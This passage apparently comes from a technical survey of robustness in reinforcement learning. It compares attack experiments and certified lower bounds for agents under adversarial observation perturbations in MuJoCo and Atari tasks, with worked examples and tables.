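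Partial policy iteration reduces that number by evaluating each policy only approximately before improving it. Approximation errors could make some earlier methods of this kind cycle forever, but Ho and colleagues prove that theirs converges at least as fast as the rate guaranteed for value iteration. They report that it was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration in their experiments.

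Ho and colleagues (2026) extend the s-rectangular approach to $L_2$ balls and to sets based on divergences such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Their methods reduce each update to a few problems of finding, among the distributions that meet a given condition, the one closest to the estimate. Ho and colleagues report that these methods run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, with running times often only a logarithmic factor above those for ordinary MDPs.

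Abate and colleagues report times for solving whole models on a laptop. With an interval for each uncertain probability, PRISM took about 2 seconds for grids of 100 and 900 states and about 50 seconds for 10,000 states. Fixed start-up time probably accounts for most of the run on the two smaller grids, since their times are similar. For s-rectangular sets, the researchers' own unoptimised code took about 7 seconds for 100 states, 50 seconds for 400 and 163 seconds for 900.

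All these methods work through the states one by one. If every transition is possible, a model with 10,000 states and four actions has 400 million probabilities, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A model with 100,000 states needs 320 gigabytes. Grids need much less memory because each cell leads to only a few others. A policy that sees a greyscale screen of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible inputs, so no table can list them. These methods therefore cannot compute the exact gap for such a policy, and one cannot safely extrapolate it from small models. Even among small models, the same increase in $\tau$ produced a loss of 6.3 points in the ten-state machine model and 14.2 points in the six-state health model.

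## Attack experiments on trained agents

When a policy is too large for exact calculation, researchers usually attack the trained agent's observations and record the reward it earns. The adversary could choose any attack the researchers try, so the expected reward under that attack is an upper bound on the worst-case value. A sound fixed point over an enlarged attack set gives a lower bound.

In the running example, suppose an attacker forces $a_2$ only at every second step, starting with the first. The discounted return is then $(0.5+0.9)/(1-0.81)\approx7.37$. With all three actions in the adversary's set, the fixed point is 0. These two numbers are upper and lower bounds on the worst-case value, which is 5.

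Attacks can show that an agent is fragile, but not that it is robust. Proving that one agent has a higher worst-case value than another requires a lower bound for the first that exceeds the reward the second keeps under some attack. Most experiments give only upper bounds for both agents, so they cannot prove which has the higher worst-case value.

The two bounds must also refer to the same quantity. Experiments usually report an episode's total undiscounted reward, while the fixed points in earlier sections give discounted reward. A lower bound on the discounted reward is not necessarily a lower bound on the total.

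### Simulated robots and video games

Liang and colleagues ran the first large test of agents trained with a worst-case Bellman operator for observation attacks. They used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and four Atari games. In the Atari games, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255 or 3/255 of the brightness range.

Some of the attacks look only one step ahead. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes ten gradient steps to find an observation that changes the agent's action, MinBest makes the agent's preferred action less likely, and MaxDiff makes the action as different as possible from the usual one. Robust Sarsa uses learned action values to steer the agent towards harmful actions. SA-RL and PA-AD train an attacker by reinforcement learning, which amounts to solving the adversary's MDP. If that training found the best attack, the upper bound would equal the worst-case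 value, but the training isn't guaranteed to find it.

The researchers trained 30 agents with each method and reported results for one with medium performance. For each learned attack on the robots, they trained 100 attackers and reported the lowest average reward over 50 episodes. For the games, they used 10 random seeds. The game results are averages over 50 episodes according to the main text, but over 1,000 according to the appendix, which lists the same results.

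Picking the lowest of 100 noisy averages exaggerates the damage a little. For the agent on the HalfCheetah robot, the standard deviation between episodes is 172, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 24. If all 100 attackers were equally strong, the lowest average would be about 60 points too low, a small error compared with a score of 4,269.

#### Results on the games

In the game BankHeist, under the PA-AD attack with changes of up to 3/255, the agent of Liang and colleagues scored 754 points. Agents trained with two earlier robust methods, RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN, scored 508 and 489, and a standard agent scored 102. Without an attack, all four scored between 1,178 and 1,308.

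The paper calls PA-AD the strongest attack, but the simpler PGD attack reduced the standard agent's score to 0. PGD lowered that agent's score more than PA-AD did in all four games. The best upper bound on each agent's worst-case score is therefore its lowest score under any of the attacks.

| Game | Standard agent | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Agent with worst-case critic | Same agent, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
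| Pong | −21 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 21 |
| Freeway | 0 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 31.2 |
| BankHeist | 0 | 489 | 508 | 754 | 1,220 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 4,214 | 1,290 | 8,239 | 44,156 |

No agent can score below −21 in Pong or below 0 in the other games. The attacks reduced the standard agent to these minimum scores, so its worst case is known. For the robust agents, the score under attack is an upper bound on the worst case, and the minimum score is the only lower bound available. In BankHeist, the worst case is between 0 and 754 for the new agent and between 0 and 489 for SA-DQN. The new agent scored higher under the same attacks, which is some evidence that it is more robust, but a better attack could reverse the order.

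The results depend heavily on the size of the attack. Under a PA-AD attack of size 1/255, the three robust agents scored 1,096, 1,054 and 1,035 points in BankHeist, so they are hard to tell apart.

#### Results on the robots

The strongest competitor on the robots was PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker against it. The table again gives the lowest score under any attack.

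| Robot | Largest change to a reading | Standard agent | PA-ATLA | Agent with worst-case critic | Same agent, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | −660 | 3,840 | 4,269 | 6,032 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 160 | 1,529 | 2,390 | 3,616 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 804 | 2,248 | 2,722 | 4,156 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −2,580 | 2,986 | 3,164 | 5,596 |

On Hopper, the two robust methods score almost the same under the PA-AD attack, at 2,579 and 2,521. But under SA-RL, PA-ATLA's score is almost 1,000 points lower than under PA-AD, while the other agent's is fewer than 200 points lower. PA-ATLA trained against PA-AD attackers, so it probably learned to resist that kind of attack in particular. Liang and colleagues make a similar point about Walker2d, where the PA-ATLA agent hops on one leg while theirs lowers its body.

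#### What caused the improvement

Liang and colleagues tested some parts of the training method separately. Without the weights that emphasise important states, the agents earned less reward under attack. Adding these weights to the older SA-PPO method, the version of SA-DQN for continuous actions, made it more robust too. Removing the entire penalty for responding differently to nearby observations also lowered the scores, but on Hopper the agent still did better than those trained against learned attackers. The researchers conclude that most of the gain comes from choosing actions with high estimated worst-case values.

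They also tried 40 weights for this worst-case term. A larger weight raised the reward under attack and lowered the reward without one.

These experiments don't test the lower bound itself. A critic can improve a policy by ranking actions well even if its values are too high, and the plots compare only the trends of the estimated and attacked rewards. The experiments therefore measure only the upper side of the interval.

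The saving in training time is easier to establish. The method needs no attacker, so it took 2.3 hours and 2 million steps on Hopper, compared with 5.2 hours and 5 million steps for PA-ATLA. On Ant it took 8.7 hours and 7.5 million steps, compared with 12.3 hours and 10 million for PA-ATLA. With only 7.5 million steps on Ant, PA-ATLA's lowest score fell from 2,986 to 1,765. On the Atari games, the method took about 18 hours to train, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN.

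### Did earlier scores hold up?

The same experiments show what happened to older defences when someone attacked them harder. Many of their scores fell sharply.

| Agent and task | Score under a weaker attack | Score under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1,176 (PGD) | 489 (PA-AD) |
| SA-DQN, Freeway | 30 (PGD) | 9.5 (PA-AD) |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 20,678 (PGD) | 4,214 (MinBest) |
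| SA-PPO, Ant | 4,662 (MaxDiff) | −1,296 (PA-AD) |
| ATLA, Ant | 3,765 (SA-RL) | 220 (PA-AD) |

ATLA is the predecessor of PA-ATLA and trains against SA-RL attackers. Like the PA-ATLA agent on Hopper, the ATLA agent in the last row resisted the kind of attack it had trained against but did badly against another. The agents trained with these defences still each scored higher than the standard agent under the strongest attack.

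Liang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had an interest in the result. But they tuned the learned attacks on the robots separately for each agent, which makes the comparison fairer. Their own method's scores could fall in the same way, because those scores are also upper bounds from the attacks available at the time.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), who had no training method of their own in *CROP*, evaluated SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents released by the original developers. They found these agents the most robust on Freeway and Pong. This independent evaluation reproduced the advantage over standard training, but not the size of the scores under attack. *CROP* also provides a proven lower bound on the reward, which attack experiments usually lack.

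### Searching every trajectory an attack could cause

Wu and colleagues smooth the agent's action values to find out which actions an attack can force. At each step, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of many copies of the observation, average the resulting action values, and take the action with the highest average. The results below apply to this smoothed policy, not the original one.

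Rescale the smoothed values so that they lie between 0 and 1, and call them $q_1\ge q_2\ge\dots$. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When an observation moves by a distance of $\epsilon$, each $\Phi^{-1}(q_i)$ changes by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. The top action's value can fall by that much while another action's value rises by the same amount, so action $k$ cannot overtake the top action if

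$$\epsilon<\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_k)\Big].$$

With $\sigma=1$ and smoothed values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for three actions, an attack must be at least about 0.127 in size to force the second action and at least 0.253 to force the third. An attack of size 0.2 might therefore force the second action but cannot force the third. The top action and the actions that this test cannot rule out form an over-approximation of the attack set.

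The algorithm then builds a tree from a given state, adding a branch for each action in the set at every state it reaches. The environment is deterministic, so each action leads to one next state. The lowest total reward along any path of $H$ steps is a lower bound on the policy's total reward under attack.

This is the worst-case Bellman update applied $H$ times, starting from zero and without discounting. The tree contains only states that an attack might reach, and it uses the environment's rewards instead of a critic, so critic errors do not affect the bound. The algorithm stores the states it has explored. If rewards cannot be negative, it also stops exploring a path once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far.

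#### The width of the interval

Wu and colleagues compare the bound with the reward under a 10-step PGD attack from the same starting state. They plot the widths and describe them in words.

| Task | Steps covered | Gap between the bound and the attacked reward |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 200 | Zero over a wide range of attack sizes for the more robust agents |
| Pong | 200 | Useful bounds only for weak attacks and little smoothing |
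| CartPole | 10 | Zero until the attack becomes large |
| Highway | 10 | Clearly above zero for two methods with heavy smoothing |

Where the gap is zero, the worst-case reward is known for that starting state and number of steps. On Freeway, one version of SA-DQN is guaranteed 3 points at $\epsilon=0.001$ with $\sigma=0.005$. RADIAL-DQN is guaranteed 2 points at $\epsilon=1.2$ with $\sigma=0.75$ but only 1 point with $\sigma=1$, so the bound depends on the amount of smoothing.

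These attack sizes measure the combined change to all pixels as a Euclidean distance, so they are not comparable with 3/255 per pixel. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 greyscale image by 3/255 is a Euclidean change of 0.99, so a guarantee at $\epsilon=1$ would cover that attack. For a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, the guarantee would have to hold at $\epsilon=3.7$.

The horizons are short. The Freeway agents tested by Liang and colleagues score between 30 and 34 points in a full game without an attack, so a guarantee of 2 or 3 points covers only a small part of a game. Because so few total scores are possible, the bound and the reward under attack are also more likely to coincide. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the search covers 10 steps, although the same study uses 200 steps for its other certificates.

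When there is a gap between the two bounds, either one may be loose. PGD attacks each step without planning ahead, so the reward under attack may be higher than the true worst case. A better attack would follow the worst path in the tree and search in each state for a false observation that makes the agent take the next action on that path. If this search succeeded at every step, the two bounds would be equal.

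#### Which states are easy to attack

In Pong, the size of attack needed to change the agent's action rises each time the ball approaches the agent's paddle and falls to a low level when the ball has left the screen. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent's moves hardly matter when there is no ball to hit, so its action values are close together and a small change reverses their order.

Liang and colleagues found that action values differ most in similar states, where the paddle is close to the ball. An adversary in Pong thus has the most freedom in states where it can do the least harm. Extra actions in an approximate attack set matter little in those states, because only the drop in the minimum worst-case value counts, but they do enlarge the tree.

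#### Limits of the search

With three possible actions at each of 200 steps, there are about $3\times10^{95}$ paths. Pruning and caching states shorten the search, but the running time can still grow exponentially. In the experiments, the search took between a few hours and five days. Smoothing a single state required 10,000 evaluations of the network, which took 2 to 9 seconds.

The result covers one starting state. If the environment were random, the tree would also have to branch over chance outcomes and average them.

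The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the smoothed values are estimated from samples. Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error in each state, so if an attack could affect $N$ states, the confidence is $0.95^N$, which falls below one half at 14 states. They argue that $N$ is usually small because a real attacker can perturb only a few steps, but the bound is meant to hold against an adversary that attacks at every step.

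With a 5% risk of error per estimate, the margin for sampling error is 1.2% of the range of action values. Dividing that risk by 1,000 raises the margin to only 2.2% and keeps the total risk over 1,000 estimates at 5%.

### Guarantees for whole episodes

For longer horizons, one can skip the tree and treat an episode's total reward as a function of the whole sequence of observation errors. The policy adds fresh random noise to each observation and acts on the result. An attack shifts the distribution of the noisy observations, but a small shift has a limited effect on the distribution of rewards.

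If the adversary moves each of $H$ observations by up to $\epsilon$, it moves the sequence by up to $\epsilon\sqrt H$. Wu and colleagues show that the expected reward then falls by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\epsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min}),$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible totals. Over 500 steps, this exceeds the whole range once $\epsilon$ is more than about $0.056\sigma$. They describe the bound as too loose for practical use.

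The bound on the median reward is tighter. Under attack, the median is at least the $\Phi(-\epsilon\sqrt H/\sigma)$ quantile of the noisy policy's unattacked rewards. With 500 steps and $\epsilon=0.1\sigma$, the unattacked policy exceeds this bound about 98.7% of the time. With 10,000 sampled episodes, the method stops working at about $\epsilon=0.15\sigma$, because the quantile is too far into the lower tail to estimate.

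Both of these bounds have a limitation that the tree search does not. Their proof assumes that the adversary fixes its errors in advance, but a real attacker can see the current state, which depends on the noise so far. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the PGD attack in the same experiments, which computes each perturbation from the current state.

#### A budget for the episode

In concurrent work, Kumar and coauthors proved a guarantee against adversaries that adapt. They limit the combined $\ell_2$ norm of all perturbations in an episode. An attack of size at most $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps has a combined norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt H$, so a guarantee for that budget covers it. But the guarantee must then hold against a stronger adversary, since a budget that covers changes of 0.01 at each of 200 steps also allows a single change of about 0.14.

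Under an attack with budget $\tau$, an event that has probability $p$ without the attack has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\tau/\sigma)$. Suppose the noisy policy completes a task 90% of the time without an attack. With $\tau=\sigma$, it still completes the task at least 61% of the time, and with $\tau=2\sigma$, at least 24%.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) bounds the expected value of a return that can take many values by bounding the probability that it exceeds each reward level, then integrating those bounds over the levels. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean directly by treating the attack as a change in the probability distribution of the observations.

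Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to decision-makers who dislike variation in rewards. For a total reward $X$, they bound

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big],\qquad\beta<0,$$

which is roughly the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance when $\beta$ is close to zero. If $X$ is 0 or 10 with equal probability and $\beta=-0.1$, the result is 3.80, compared with a mean of 5. Since it never exceeds the mean, a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the expected reward, though usually a looser one.

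In tests on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, Li and colleagues found that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed rewards than agents trained on the mean alone, especially when the attack budget was large. But past a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the guarantee because the policies became too cautious. This was true even when they certified the ordinary mean.

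These whole-episode methods need only sampled episodes from the noisy policy, not an attack set or a Bellman update, so they can handle long horizons and random environments. But they do not account for which perturbations harm the agent, and a policy that cannot tolerate noise will have a low guarantee regardless of how it responds to attacks.

### A soft worst-case operator

The critic of Liang and colleagues requires bounds on the policy's actions and a search for the worst action. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the strict minimum with a softer one. Its adversary chooses a probability distribution over false observations and is penalized for departing from a reference distribution, such as the uniform one over the allowed observations.

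If the penalty is $\alpha$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence and we leave out the paper's separate entropy term, the minimum has a closed form. For a deterministic policy, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=-\alpha\log\,\mathbb E_{\tilde s}\Big[e^{-Q(s,\pi(\tilde s))/\alpha}\Big],$$

where $\tilde s$ follows the reference distribution. Changing every action value by at most $d$ changes this expression by at most $d$, so the update is still a contraction with factor $\gamma$.

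In the running example, the reference distribution is uniform on readings from $-1$ to $1$. A quarter of these readings produce $a_2$ and the rest produce $a_1$.

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Limit of the soft updates |
|---|---|
| Very large | 8.75 |
| 0.1 | 6.37 |
| 0.01 | 5.14 |
| Approaching 0 | 5 |

The soft limit is an upper bound on the true worst-case value, because the penalty restrains the adversary and is also added to the value. It therefore gives no guarantee of worst-case performance, although it may still be a good training signal.

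The soft version doesn't require training a separate attacker. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, when the policy is fixed, the adversary's value function is the negative of the agent's, so the agent's own critic is enough to find the soft worst attack. The method can also reuse old experience with continuous actions, whereas earlier methods that alternate between training the agent and the attacker need fresh data from the current policy.

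### Attacks that build up over time

Xu and colleagues test agents that must keep a safety cost below a threshold while the attacker changes its perturbation gradually. Across four tasks, they report costs up to 190.77 times lower than those of existing methods and rewards up to 1.34 times as high.

For costs, the upper and lower bounds of the interval swap. The cost under a particular attack is a lower bound on the worst-case cost, so a low measured cost does not prove that the agent is safe. An agent that withstands every gradual attack may still fail against an attacker that can choose freely at every step.

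A large ratio can also come from a small denominator. Costs that fall from 19 to 0.1 and from 1,900 to 10 both fall by a factor of 190, but with a limit of 5, only the first agent is within it. Certifying that an agent stays within the limit requires an upper bound on its worst-case cost, which a critic trained with the minimum in the printed loss would not provide.
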